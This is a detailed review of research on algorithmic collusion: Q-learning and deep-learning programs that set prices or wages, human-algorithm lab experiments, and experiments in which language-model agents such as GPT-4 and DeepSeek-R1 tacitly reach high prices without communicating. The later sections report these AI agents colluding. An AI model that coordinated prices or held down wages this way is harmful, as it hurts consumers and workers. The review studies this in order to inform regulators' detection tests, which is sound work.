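Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) ran the most thorough check of the forced-deviation test in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market as Calvano and colleagues, switched learning off, and found the same pattern. The rival's price fell after a forced cut, both prices recovered, and the cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs.

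They then forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, which helps its rival. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival's price still dropped, from about 1.78 to 1.51, before recovering. Epivent and Lambin had found the same thing earlier. A strategy that punishes every departure from the usual price, in either direction, is possible in theory, but Epivent and Lambin note that nothing like it appears in documented human collusion.

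The recovery may not reveal much either. Once learning is off, the last two prices determine the next two, so a pair of programs follows a fixed route through the 225 states until it repeats. In 89 per cent of pairs, all 225 starting points led to the same final price or cycle, so prices would have returned after any disturbance. Pairs of random tables, which had learned nothing, also returned to their starting price 70 per cent of the time, though more slowly. Calvano and colleagues had noticed that most of their pairs returned from any starting point, but took it as a sign that the programs had learned to restart cooperation.

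Other deviations can also be more profitable than a forced one-period cut. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best possible plan against each rival's fixed strategy, allowing for all the rival's reactions. The plan raised discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average, and both programs were already playing their best response in only one of the 1,024 pairs. In five pairs trained to Calvano and colleagues' stricter stopping rule, the average gain was 10.4 per cent.

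Calvano and colleagues had found much less room for improvement. About half of their sessions reached a Nash equilibrium on the usual path of play, and the average program gave up only 0.2 per cent of its profit. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe that this earlier check considered only a single price change, after which the program returned to its old strategy. If so, the two results are compatible, because a longer plan can raise profit even when no single change would.

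The estimate of 17.5 per cent probably overstates what a real competitor could gain, because finding the best plan requires knowing the rival's whole Q-table, and a rival that was still learning would adapt. But a competitor could profit from undercutting without the best plan. For ordinary Q-learning, the evidence now suggests that the high prices are real and that the threat of punishment does not fully explain them.

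Recent mathematical work shows that either explanation is possible. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove that Q-learning sellers can become locked into a high price once they stop experimenting, and calculate a minimum probability of this happening. Their proof follows one simple path, in which every estimate starts at zero and the sellers happen to charge the same high price throughout the experimental phase. The sellers never undercut each other, so they never learn that doing so would be profitable.

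The same argument works for the competitive price, so chance can determine which of the two prices emerges. Chica and colleagues also identify tables that produce a grim trigger strategy, in which one deviation ends cooperation for good. This strategy is an equilibrium if the sellers are patient enough. The minimum probability they calculate is for a path on which the sellers choose the same price every time, so it becomes very small as the experimental phase gets longer. The result proves that high prices can emerge this way but is little help in estimating how often they do.

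### Competitors in lockstep

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026), in *Artificial Collusion*, doubt that competing firms would ever recreate the conditions of these simulations. In the simulations, both sellers use the same algorithm, with the same settings and the same list of prices. They switch it on at the same moment and keep it running for as long as learning takes. The first alternative pricing rule that den Boer and colleagues tried outperformed this algorithm, so each seller would have a reason to switch. They argue that firms would probably need an explicit cartel agreement to stay synchronised.

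They conclude that competition agencies have no reason yet to be overly suspicious of pricing algorithms, except those that carry out a cartel agreement or that a programmer designed to collude. They say it "remains to be seen" whether other algorithms could pose a threat.

This is a strong argument against expecting collusion between firms that choose their software independently. It is weaker where competitors subscribe to the same vendor's product, because they may get the same code and similar settings without discussing it. The argument is also specific to Q-learning, and an algorithm that learned faster would need rivals to stay synchronized for less time.

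### Newer algorithms

Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that two advanced methods that use neural networks were worse at learning to collude than ordinary Q-learning, which is simpler. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces Q-learning's table with a network that estimates the value of each price, and usually trains on stored past observations as well as the latest one. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the pricing rule itself in small steps.

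Deng and colleagues tested these methods in three versions of a two-seller market, including one with limits on production capacity and one modelled on Calvano and colleagues' market. DQN and PPO generally settled closer to the Nash price than Q-learning did, and pairing DQN with PPO tended to make high prices even less likely. Both also soon out-earned competing Q-learning programs that had already finished training, which supports den Boer and colleagues' point that a firm using Q-learning would have good reason to replace it.

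Other studies of neural networks have found high prices. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) reviews several of them, including one by Hettich in which DQN reached collusive prices faster than ordinary Q-learning. In *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024), the programs kept prices above the competitive level in a wide range of simulated markets. Their average profits exceeded the monopoly benchmark, partly because their prices oscillated.

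*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on how quickly pricing algorithms can learn to collude. Frick used soft actor-critic, a method in which one neural network estimates the value of prices and another chooses them. After each observation, the program revises its estimates for nearby prices as well as for the one it charged. It also experiments most where its estimates are most uncertain, and it can charge any price within a range instead of picking from a list. Two such programs could reach a collusive outcome in about 50,000 periods, or six years if each period lasted an hour. That is still slow, but it is much faster than Q-learning, which takes about a million periods.

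The rival's response made a one-period price cut unprofitable in only 36 per cent of cases. In most of the others the cut was profitable, but typically by only hundredths of a per cent. These small gains make the outcome look more stable than it would if the programs had simply failed to learn, although a one-period test can miss more profitable plans, as it did for Q-learning.

These results do not show that more capable algorithms collude either more or less. PPO, DQN and soft actor-critic use different methods to maximize profit, and results for DQN alone varied between studies. A finding about one algorithm in one market is therefore weak evidence about other algorithms or markets.

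### What the programs can observe

The outcome also depends on what information a program uses. Possnig (2023), as summarised by Chica and colleagues, studied actor-critic programs that repeatedly choose how much to produce. Possnig derived the possible long-run outcomes mathematically, whereas simulations show only where particular runs ended up. When a program learns in small steps, the random ups and downs largely average out, and a differential equation describes how its strategy changes. The strategies that can last are the equation's stable points, to which the programs return after a small disturbance.

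Possnig showed that programs that react to more information than the last period's price have a positive probability of converging to a collusive equilibrium. In 2024 Possnig related the folk theorem to the outcomes that many kinds of learning program, including Q-learning, can reach. The folk theorem is the general result behind the earlier finding that patient employers could sustain many different wages. Frick objects that the 2023 proofs do not cover the large neural networks and randomised strategies in soft actor-critic. The proofs also assume that programs maximise discounted profit, which Frick considers the wrong objective for such networks.

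Regulators may not be able to prevent collusion by limiting what pricing programs observe. Hiding rivals' prices may make punishment harder without making competition any easier to learn. Calvano and colleagues' memoryless programs did price almost competitively, which suggests that such limits could work. But in experiments by Eschenbaum and colleagues, Q-learning programs that could see only their own last price kept colluding when they met new opponents, while programs that also saw their rival's price went back to competing. The programs in *By Fair Means or Foul* also reached high prices without seeing their competitors' prices.

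Ignoring rivals can even raise prices through a simple statistical error. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, simulate two sellers whose expected sales are each

2.5 − p + 0.4q,

where p is the seller's own price and q is its rival's. The sellers maximise revenue, and there are no costs. The Nash price is 1.56 and the collusive price is 2.08.

Now suppose that each seller estimates demand from its own prices and sales and leaves out q. If the two prices happen to rise and fall together, p and q are always equal, so sales in the data equal 2.5 − 0.6p. Customers seem less sensitive to price than they are, because each time the seller charged more, its rival did too. The best price according to this estimate is 2.5/1.2, or 2.08, which is the collusive price. The sellers reach it without threatening each other or looking at each other's prices. If the prices had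 varied independently, each seller would have estimated the correct slope of −1, and both would have ended up at 1.56.

An employer's software could make the same mistake. If competing employers tend to change pay at the same time and the program doesn't account for this, few workers would arrive when it raised pay. Its estimate would be close to the lower, market-wide elasticity, so it would set pay too low.

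*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) identifies conditions under which this kind of error leads to high prices. Wu and Zeevi are less worried about it. They find that when sellers who ignore each other experiment less and less over time, prices can end up anywhere from near the competitive level to near the collusive level, depending on chance. If the sellers keep experimenting, prices converge to the competitive level, although the experiments cost them some revenue.

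In Wu and Zeevi's model, sellers who take their rivals' prices into account earn more than those who don't, whatever the others do. Every seller would therefore choose to do so, and prices would be competitive. This is a reason to expect the statistical error to disappear when firms can see what competitors charge, but it is a weaker one in labour markets, where pay is often secret. The model also cannot rule out tacit collusion, because its sellers maximise only current revenue and so have no reason to punish a rival at their own expense.

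### From simulated markets to real ones

These simulations show that learning programs can reach high prices without communicating, and they let researchers examine how this happens. Researchers cannot use them to estimate how common it is in real markets. The 85 per cent profit gain is an average over repeated runs in one artificial market, not the probability that two real competitors will collude.

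Firms rarely disclose what software they use, and *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) found no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in pricing. Neural-network methods may be closer to commercial practice. Deng and colleagues cite large field experiments at the Chinese retailer Alibaba in which these methods priced better than people did, but those experiments measured profitability and did not test for collusion.

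The simulated markets are also much simpler than real ones. Calvano and colleagues varied most complications one at a time and did not test lasting changes in one firm's costs or demand. A firm may cut its price only because its costs have fallen, and a rival that punished the cut would start a needless price war. The random entry and exit of a competitor, which is common in real markets, reduced collusion more than any other complication they tested.

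The forced-deviation test requires control of the programs, but an outsider with good data from a real market would see only the prices that firms charged. Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition agencies could subpoena suspect software and test it in a simulation of the industry. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's results imply that such a test should also include forced price increases, unfamiliar opponents and a search for the most profitable deviation, because a price that falls and recovers after a forced cut does not prove collusion.

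## Simulations of algorithms that set wages

Researchers have simulated employers far less often than sellers. In the most direct study, Dawid and colleagues had learning programs set pay in the two-employer market described earlier, where the Nash wage is 19.6 and the collusive wage is 5.2. Pay usually settled near one of these two wages, depending on whether each program trained on a sample of its past experience or only on its latest observation.

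### Employers run by deep Q-networks

In each period, both programs post one of 28 wages between 2 and 23.6, and the 104 workers choose where to work, if anywhere. Each program then uses its own profit to update its estimates of how good each wage is.

The programs are deep Q-networks. Where pay is public, each program chooses its wage based on the pair of wages the two employers posted in the previous period. A Q-learning table covering every pair of wages would need about 22,000 cells. The neural network instead has roughly 2,200 adjustable weights, so each adjustment also changes the estimates for wages the program did not post.

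To learn, the program compares its estimate with a target:

y = π + δ × max Q̃(s′, w′).

This is the same sum as in ordinary Q-learning, except that Q̃ is an older copy of the network. The program refreshes this copy every 10,000 periods so that the target doesn't change with every adjustment. The program adjusts the network's weights slightly to shrink the squared gap between estimate and target.

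As in the pricing simulations, random choices become rarer over time, falling to 5 per cent after 50,000 periods and 0.25 per cent after 100,000.

A standard deep Q-network also uses experience replay. Here the program stores its last 100,000 observations, each consisting of the situation, the wage it posted, the profit and the situation that followed. Every period it trains on 32 of these, drawn at random, so it uses each observation about 32 times before discarding it. Engineers use replay because consecutive observations tend to be alike, and a network that trains on them in order can lose what it learned earlier. The Q-learning programs in most pricing simulations learn only from the latest period, without replay. To match those programs, Dawid and colleagues cut both the memory and the sample to a single observation.

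They tested both versions on a platform with public wages, like Mechanical Turk, and on one with private wages, like Upwork. The simulated workers don't bid for jobs on the private platform, however. It differs from the public one only in that each program has access to its own last wage but not its rival's.

Dawid and colleagues ran each version 100 times for 500,000 periods.

| Market | With replay | Without replay |
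|---|---|---|
| Two employers, rival's wage visible | Close to 19.6 in the vast majority of runs, after about 200,000 periods | Close to 5.2 in most runs, after about 100,000 periods |
| Two employers, rival's wage hidden | Close to 19.6 in the vast majority of runs, after about 350,000 periods | Close to 5.2 in most runs, after about 100,000 periods |
| Four or five employers | Close to the Nash wage | Close to the Nash wage |

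Without replay, pay ended well below 19.6 in every two-employer run, although in a few runs it fell only partway to the collusive wage. Learning was slow in all versions. If employers changed pay once an hour, 100,000 periods would take more than 11 years.

Later work from TU Darmstadt, Bielefeld University and the Université Côte d'Azur supports the same conclusion. Ground News' *When the algorithm determines wages* (2026) reports that the simulated programs in this work learned to set very low wages without communicating when only a few firms competed.

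The evidence from product markets is too mixed to conclude that replay, a normal part of a deep Q-network, makes standard software safe. *By Fair Means or Foul* also used deep Q-networks and found high prices, whereas Deng and colleagues' networks stayed closer to the Nash price. The two studies differ in many other ways, so it is hard to say how much replay contributed to either result.

### Why replay could matter

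Dawid and colleagues don't explain why replay has such a large effect, but their model suggests a plausible reason. Early in a run, both programs choose wages almost at random. Against such a rival, an employer paying 5.2 earns about 507 per period on average, and one paying about 15 earns about 930. A program that keeps sampling from this phase has plenty of evidence that very low pay is a mistake. Once both programs pay about 15, the most profitable reply is 17.3. The best reply to 17.3 is about 18.5, and further best replies lead to 19.6.

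A program that trains only on its latest observation keeps no record of earlier ones. If the two wages happen to fall together, each program's latest data show that profit rose when pay fell. The program has little recent evidence of what would happen if it alone changed its wage. In effect, it treats the market-wide labour supply elasticity as the elasticity its own firm faces. Nobody stops working until pay falls below 5.2, so 5.2 is the best wage under this wrong assumption.

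This is the same kind of process as the spontaneous coupling that Banchio and Mantegazza described for sellers, and it does not depend on a threat of retaliation. It would also explain why pay recovers when there are four or five employers, since that many wages are less likely to drift down together.

### How robust the result is

The difference between the two versions persisted under most of the changes that Dawid and colleagues made to the market. In one test, workers' productivity varied at random by up to 20 per cent around its average of 30. In another, one employer's workers were permanently more productive than the other's. At the largest gap, the two groups produced 24 and 36, which gives Nash wages of 17.6 and 21.6 and collusive wages of 2.2 and 8.2. In both tests, programs with replay paid about the Nash wage and programs without it colluded.

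Technical settings mattered somewhat more. Without replay, pay stayed below the Nash wage when Dawid and colleagues varied the size of each learning step a hundredfold. It also stayed below the Nash wage when they removed one of the network's two hidden layers, but it ended further from the collusive wage.

The programs without replay went wrong only when the best wage depended on another program that was learning at the same time. When workers' preferences between the two jobs were so strong that the employers no longer competed, these programs found the most profitable wage, just as those with replay did.

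Full collusion seems to require more than a short memory. When Dawid and colleagues shortened the memory from 100,000 observations to as few as 100, pay fell below the Nash wage only if the program also refreshed the older copy of its network infrequently, and pay always stayed well above 5.2. Training on one observation at a time may be as important, because averaging over 32 dampens the effect of any single one. A version that drew single observations from a long memory would separate the two effects, but Dawid and colleagues don't report one.

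### Low pay when the rival's wage is hidden

When the algorithms learned without replay, wages fell just as far on the private platform, which hid pay, as on the public one, although hiding pay should in theory make collusion harder.

With learning switched off, a program on the private platform cannot retaliate, because its only input is its own last wage. If it has settled on paying 5.2 after a period in which it paid 5.2, it will keep paying that whatever its rival pays. The rival could therefore raise its wage to 12.4 and earn 20 per cent more in every period. In most runs, neither program learned to do this, which is consistent with a failure to learn to compete.

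A program that is still learning can respond in a cruder way. If its rival raised pay to 12.4, its own profit would fall from 1,290 to about 397, and its estimate for a wage of 5.2 would fall too. It might then try a higher wage, which would reduce the rival's gain. This could deter the rival only if the response were regular enough for the rival to learn the pattern, which is possible, but there is no sign of it in the results.

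The simulations also barely tested whether the low wages, once formed, would survive a raise. With the main settings, each program makes about 17,000 random choices over a whole run, but on average only one run in ten would include any by a given program after period 200,000. Pay that stays at 5.2 for the remaining 300,000 periods has therefore faced almost no random raises.

More experimentation did not eliminate collusion, however. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) distinguishes between collusive-looking outcomes caused by too little experimentation and those caused by the learning rule itself. In the slowest schedule that Dawid and colleagues tried, the programs still chose at random 5 per cent of the time when the run ended, yet those without replay colluded, which points to the learning rule. A program that trains on each experiment once and then discards it may retain too little of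 what the experiment showed.

Adding employers should weaken both tacit collusion and coupling, so its effect fits either explanation. Calvano and colleagues' memoryless sellers did not end up with high prices, but the employers on the private platform remembered their own last wage, which may be enough to keep two programs' wages moving together.

Failure to learn to compete is the better explanation for low wages on the platform where wages are hidden. On the platform where wages are public, the programs could have learned to retaliate. Outcomes on the two platforms were similar, which suggests that the programs did not learn to retaliate, but this evidence is only indirect.

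### Tests that would separate the explanations

The simplest test would be to set the discount factor to zero, so that each program maximized only its current profit and the threat of future retaliation could not affect the wage it set. If pay still fell to 5.2, retaliation could not be the cause.

Where wages are public, researchers could also apply the forced-deviation test by making one employer pay 12.4 for a single period. To retaliate, the other employer would have to respond by raising its own pay enough to make the first employer's raise unprofitable. In *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, Schildknecht (2026) repeated Calvano and colleagues' pricing simulation and again found price wars after forced deviations. Dawid and colleagues report no equivalent test for wages.

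As Lopes de Moraes and De Losso showed for prices, a response to one forced deviation is not enough to establish collusion. Researchers could also force one employer to cut its pay, to check that its rival does not react to a cut as it would to a raise. They could then switch off learning in the settled program and train a new one against it, to see whether any plan earned more than staying at 5.2. They could also report the share of simulations in which a one-period raise was unprofitable, which would be directly comparable with the figure Frick reports for price cuts.

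Anyone could run these tests, because the Java code for the model is public in Dawid, Harting and Neugart's *AI_Labormarket*.

Testing the programs against employers they had not trained with would show how durable the low wages are. In these simulations, all the employers trained together and used the same version of the software in each run. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) moved pricing programs out of the market in which they had trained, and collusion disappeared and did not return with further learning. The programs had fitted their strategies too closely to one particular rival. Collusion could survive the move if the firms had coordinated on the design of their algorithms and restricted the strategies available to them.

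Applied to wages, this experiment would need careful interpretation, because a program whose only input is its own last wage could not detect a change of rival and would at first keep paying 5.2. Pairing an employer that uses replay with one that doesn't would be more informative. If the employer with replay learned to pay 12.4 and took 36 of the other's 52 workers, low pay would last only until one employer started using replay.

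### Workers who negotiate

*Who Benefits from Salary Prediction Tools?* (Kamp, Creel and Fazelpour) simulates a market closer to salaried work, in which both firms and workers use Q-learning. It examines whether tools such as Glassdoor, which estimate salaries from data that workers share, help workers negotiate.

In each round, a firm picks a salary benchmark based either on its own employees' pay or on data pooled from several firms. It can see the pooled benchmark only if it contributes its own data. Each benchmark reports the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of pay, and the firm chooses one of these as the highest wage it will accept. A worker then chooses a firm and asks for a wage, or makes no request. If the wage is within the firm's limit, the worker gets the job at that wage. If it is higher, the firm refuses, and the worker may lose their current job and earn nothing. Kamp and colleagues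 vary the probability of this loss.

The simulations compare four markets that differ in what workers know about pay. In the first, workers know only their own wage. In the second, they see salary ranges posted by firms, and in the third, ranges predicted by the tool. In the fourth, they see posted ranges that firms may have taken from the tool. There are two types of worker, one of which starts with higher pay and explores the market more effectively. This represents differences between groups, such as men and women, in how widely they can search for jobs. Firms can tell the two types apart and set a separate limit for each.

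The tool led workers to negotiate more often and raised wages overall, especially where firms also posted salary ranges. In some market conditions, however, the pay gap between the two types of worker was wider with the tool than with posted ranges alone.

These results are less informative about collusion. Firms have access to the pooled benchmark in all four markets, so comparing the markets cannot isolate the benchmark's effect on pay. A low wage in this model also does not imply that firms are coordinating, because workers who fear losing their jobs may ask for too little.

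The model does illustrate another way benchmarks could hold pay down. A firm never accepts a request above the 90th percentile of the pay in its chosen data, so new offers can rise only as far as the highest wage somebody already earns. If every firm started with pay well below what workers add to revenue, competition could not close the gap, even if no firm ever responded to a rival. This cap results from how Kamp and colleagues designed the firms' choices, and real employers can exceed a benchmark when they need to. It would matter in practice to the extent that managers treat the top of a recommended range as a limit.

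### Platforms with customers as well as workers

The employers in these models compete only for workers. Ride-hailing and delivery platforms also compete for customers. Customers wait less when a platform has more drivers, and drivers spend less time idle when it has more customers. Economists call this a two-sided market, and they have begun to extend Q-learning simulations to such markets.

Collusion on such a platform may not lower pay. Suppose two ride-hailing companies each charge passengers $20 for a trip, pay the driver $14 and keep $6. If collusion between their programs raised the companies' share to $9, the extra $3 could come from raising the fare to $23, cutting the driver's pay to $11, or a smaller change in both. Drivers would probably bear more of the cost where they had few other ways to earn a living and passengers could easily take a bus. Low pay could also result from competition,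 if a platform cut pay to fund lower fares and attract passengers. Researchers or investigators who looked only at wages could therefore miss collusion or infer it where there was none.

The link between drivers and passengers also changes the incentives to collude. A platform that raises pay attracts drivers from its rival, which shortens its waiting times and brings in passengers too, so breaking the collusion is more tempting than in a market for labour alone. Retaliation is more damaging for the same reason, and theory alone doesn't settle which effect is larger. The link limits how far two platforms would want to cut pay together, since every driver who quits makes the service worse for both platforms' passengers.

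In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Order Assignment and Payment Setting on Food-Delivery Platforms*, Zhao and Li study a single platform with no rival employer. The platform bundles orders, assigns them to couriers, and sets each courier's payment using data on their past behaviour. A variant of the deep Q-network learns part of this strategy. The study concerns individualised pay, not collusion, but it shows that the kind of software Dawid and colleagues studied can set each worker's pay separately. A realistic model of competing delivery apps would need to combine individualised pay with a rival that is also learning.

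### What these models leave out

The market that Dawid and colleagues simulate has little that is specific to labour. If an employer's margin is its revenue per worker minus the wage, the two employers have the same profit equation as two sellers choosing their mark-ups in a market where every customer buys. Paying 5.2 instead of 19.6 is equivalent to setting a mark-up of 24.8 instead of 10.4. The simulation therefore adds to the research on pricing more by testing a different algorithm than by studying a different kind of market.

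Workers in the model choose an employer every period at no cost, so a raise from 5.2 to 12.4 brings in 36 people at once. Real workers move to better-paying employers gradually, as they hear of openings. If a program raised pay, the employer's wage bill would rise immediately, but many of the extra workers would arrive only months later. Unless the program looked far enough ahead and kept track of staff numbers, it could learn that raises are always unprofitable. The employer could then underpay even if no rival used an algorithm. In Kamp and colleagues' model, workers can change employers, but jobs differ only in pay and workers can apply anywhere at any time.

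Long contracts would interfere with learning, because an employer cannot try thousands of random wages on salaried staff. The employer would probably have to train the algorithm in a simulation first, and what the algorithm learned about competition would depend on how the simulation modeled rival employers. Random experiments are more feasible for short online tasks, where each job is a new contract.

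A minimum wage would directly limit how far wages could fall. In the two-employer model, a legal minimum of 15 would prevent about two-thirds of the fall from 19.6 to 5.2. The minimum could also give both programs an obvious wage to settle on, as Shelkova suggested for human employers. But a program choosing from a list of numbers has no reason to favour the legal minimum unless it proves profitable.

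Neither model includes a union. Each worker in Dawid and colleagues' model can only accept or reject a wage, while those in Kamp and colleagues' model can ask for more but risk their jobs by doing so. If a union withdrew all 104 workers at 5.2, the two employers would together lose nearly 2,600 in profit for every period without staff. A union could also compare pay across employers and notice that both had cut it, which no single worker in these simulations can do.

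## Experiments with people and language models

Managers who set prices or pay by hand can also collude without talking to each other. Software makes matters worse only if it keeps prices higher, or wages lower, than the managers it replaces would have. Simulations in which every firm is a program have no human baseline, so economists have put people and algorithms into the same laboratory market. Others have replaced the algorithm with a language model, which can start setting prices without any training in the market. These experiments are about sellers, so any implications for wages have to be inferred.

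### People and Q-learning in one market

*Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) compared people with Q-learning programs in a simple market. Two or three firms sell an identical product to 60 simulated buyers, each of whom will pay up to 4 for one unit. The product costs nothing to make. Each firm picks a whole-number price from 0 to 5. The firm with the lowest price gets all the buyers, and firms that tie for the lowest price split them. The competitive price is 1 and the collusive price is 4.

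Each game had a 95 per cent chance of continuing after every round, which gives people the same reason to value future rounds as a discount factor of 0.95 gives a program. People played three games, each with new human opponents. The programs had trained against each other beforehand and no longer learned when they played against people.

| Who set the prices | Average price, two firms | Average price, three firms |
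|---|---|---|
| People only, first game | 2.14 | 1.57 |
| People only, third game | 2.84 | 2.40 |
| People only, all games | 2.48 | 1.86 |
| One algorithm, the rest people | 2.61 | 1.32 |
| Two algorithms and one person | – | 2.48 |
| Algorithms only | 3.97 | 2.26 |

Two algorithms kept the price almost at the collusive level, which two people did not manage even with practice. In markets with three firms, algorithms colluded more than beginners but no more than people who had already played two games. Replacing one of two people with an algorithm did not significantly change prices. Replacing one of three seems to have lowered them, although the evidence for that is weaker.

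The most successful algorithms had learned a strategy called win-stay lose-shift. A program using it charges 4 if every firm charged 4 or every firm charged 1 in the last round, and 1 otherwise. If a rival undercuts it, the program charges the competitive price of 1 in the next round, and if the rival also charges 1 in that round, both return to 4. The program would also drop to 1 if a rival raised its price to 5. The programs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested similarly cut their prices after a forced increase.

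Whether this strategy deters undercutting depends on the number of firms. Against one such algorithm, a person who always charges 4 earns 120 per round. Someone who alternates between 3 and 1 takes the whole market and earns 180, then earns 30 in the punishment round, an average of 105. Against two algorithms, always charging 4 earns only 80, while the same cycle earns 180 and then 20, an average of 100. Werner estimates that 29 per cent of people used this cycle in the last game in both kinds of market, even though against a single algorithm it earned them less than always charging 4. When two people faced one algorithm, both had to charge 4 in the same round to restore the high price, and they usually failed to.

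When the algorithms played only each other, the threat of punishment made undercutting unprofitable in 81 per cent of two-firm runs and 63 per cent of three-firm runs. This is better evidence of real deterrence than the larger pricing simulations provide, probably partly because six prices and two firms give a table of only 216 cells, which a program can explore thoroughly. Werner also chose the algorithm's settings for good performance. Across all the settings tried, 53 per cent of the three-firm algorithms learned to charge the competitive price.

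*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports an apparently opposite result. It uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which is like a pricing game with only a high price and a low one. If both players choose low, each earns 25. If only one chooses low, that player earns 50 and the other earns 12. The researchers set the reward for both choosing high at 32, 40 or 48, and combined each reward with four discount factors between 0.5 and 0.95.

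People cooperated more than Q-learning programs in all 12 combinations, and significantly more in eight of them. The gap was widest with a reward of 40 and a discount factor of 0.75, where people cooperated about 60 per cent of the time and the programs less than 1 per cent. When the programs explored far more during training, they cooperated more than people by two to four percentage points, but only with a discount factor of 0.95 and a reward of 40 or 48.

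Werner's two-firm algorithm trained under similar conditions. Its discount factor was 0.95, and its exploration rate fell so slowly that it still chose at random half the time after almost 70 million periods. The two studies are therefore compatible: Q-learning can collude more than people if both firms use it, both are patient and training is very long, but people are better at cooperating where cooperation is hard to sustain. People also learn to cooperate within a few games, whereas each pair of programs in Kasberger and colleagues' study trained for at least 100 million rounds.

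### When people decide whether to use the algorithm

Firms choose whether to buy pricing software, and their managers can often overrule it. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) tested these choices with 300 participants in Werner's two-firm market, with the same win-stay lose-shift algorithm. A third had to set every price themselves. Another third could hand over all pricing for a whole game, and the rest could ask for recommendations and override them. Participants practised against the algorithm first, and those who could use it saw how much it had earned in the past.

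Between 45 and 86 per cent of participants chose the algorithm, depending on the game and the version. More people used it when they could override it, but use of both versions declined over the five games. In the first game, prices averaged about 3.2 when people could delegate to the algorithm, compared with 2.5 when no algorithm was available. By the fifth game, prices were highest without the algorithm, averaging 3.1, compared with 2.7 with delegation and 2.2 with recommendations.

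When both firms delegated, the price was 4, but after the first game both did so in only about a quarter of markets. In roughly half, one participant delegated and the other did not. In about a third of these, the participant who had not delegated undercut the algorithm, charged 1 to reset it and then undercut it again. Those who had delegated earned 21 per round against such an opponent, compared with 90 otherwise, which gave them a reason not to delegate again. The undercutters also earned less than they would have by cooperating. Normann and colleagues conclude that the undercutters cared more about beating the other player than about their own profit.

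Recommendations failed for a different reason. Participants often followed advice to charge 4, but when advised to charge 1, they charged more in 32 to 43 per cent of cases. This generosity was well meant, but it prolonged the punishment because the algorithm would not recommend 4 again until both firms had charged 1.

These results are a good reason not to assume that firms will use available software as designed. However, the results may not last in a real market. Delegating was more profitable on average, whatever the other participant did, and a firm has more time to find this out than participants had in the laboratory. A company is also less likely than an individual to give up profit for the pleasure of beating a rival.

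### Language models that set prices

A Q-learning program needs years of experiments, but a large language model can propose a sensible price on the first day because it has already learned from a vast body of text. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether such models would also reach high prices.

They put two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 into the market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning, where the Nash price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. In each of the 300 periods, a model received its costs, the prices, sales and profits from up to 100 earlier periods, and its own notes from the previous period. It then explained its reasoning, updated its notes and set a price. The instructions were to maximize long-run profit. They did not mention collusion or retaliation, or reveal that the competitor was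 a program.

Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions that differed in only a few lines. One repeated that the model should do nothing to undermine profitability. The other encouraged risky experiments and stated that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the Nash level in 21 runs each. The first version produced substantially higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits close to a monopolist's. When models given the first version were asked about undercutting, their responses also included the fact that it sells more, so the difference came from emphasis rather than information.

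High prices persisted when Fish and colleagues made demand noisy, gave the firms products of unequal quality or had them use different pricing programs. The latest version of the paper reports the same pattern for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, a 2026 position paper, also reports tacit collusion by a model with only 7 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary computer, even though its initial belief was that prices should be near the Nash level.

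One of the main reasons to doubt that algorithms would collude in practice was that they learn slowly. These experiments largely remove that reason, because a few hundred price changes are enough for algorithms to learn to collude, and a delivery platform could make that many in weeks.

### Do the models fear retaliation?

Language models write down reasons for their prices, which gives researchers evidence they can't get from a Q-table. Fish and colleagues found that only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in their models' plans mentioned price wars, and 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. They then rewound the runs, replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose a price again. Prices rose by 0.04 on average, a real but small effect compared with the gap of 0.45 between the Nash and monopoly prices.

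The models also tended to lower their prices for several periods after a competitor lowered its own, and to raise them after a competitor's increase. A reward-punishment strategy would produce this pattern, but a firm that simply follows its rival's price would produce a similar one.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the weight that models were told to give future profits. They used a version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, in the same market. Two models told to use a discount factor of 0.95 settled at a price of 1.80. Two told to use a discount factor of zero settled at the Nash price of 1.47, and a pair with one of each settled at about 1.62. High prices therefore depended on the weight given to future profits, as the theory of tacit collusion predicts. This is weaker evidence than the same result would be for Q-learning, because a language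 model may treat an instruction to ignore the future as a hint to price aggressively.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* simulated markets with four sellers. During the first 30 periods, its Gemini and Claude models, made by Google and Anthropic, responded to about half of new undercuts by cutting their own prices. After that, they did so only about a fifth of the time. If three sellers stayed at the monopoly price, the fourth could raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 by cutting its price to 1.50. The high prices seem to have lasted largely because the models stopped experimenting, which is closer to failing to learn to compete than to deterring undercuts. But most of the recorded undercuts may have been small, and the models might have reacted more strongly to a large one. A forced-deviation test, in which one seller is made to cut its price, would settle this.

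### More sellers and different models

Adding sellers weakens collusion between language models, though less than the reported figures suggest. Keppo and colleagues report prices 11 per cent above the competitive level with four sellers and 3 per cent above it with five, but they measure every market against the Nash price for two sellers. The Nash price falls as sellers enter, so these figures understate how far prices are above the competitive level in the larger markets. The table instead uses the Nash and monopoly prices that the same demand formula gives for each number of sellers.

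| Sellers | Nash price | Monopoly price | Price the models reached | Share of the way from Nash to monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 73% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 100% |
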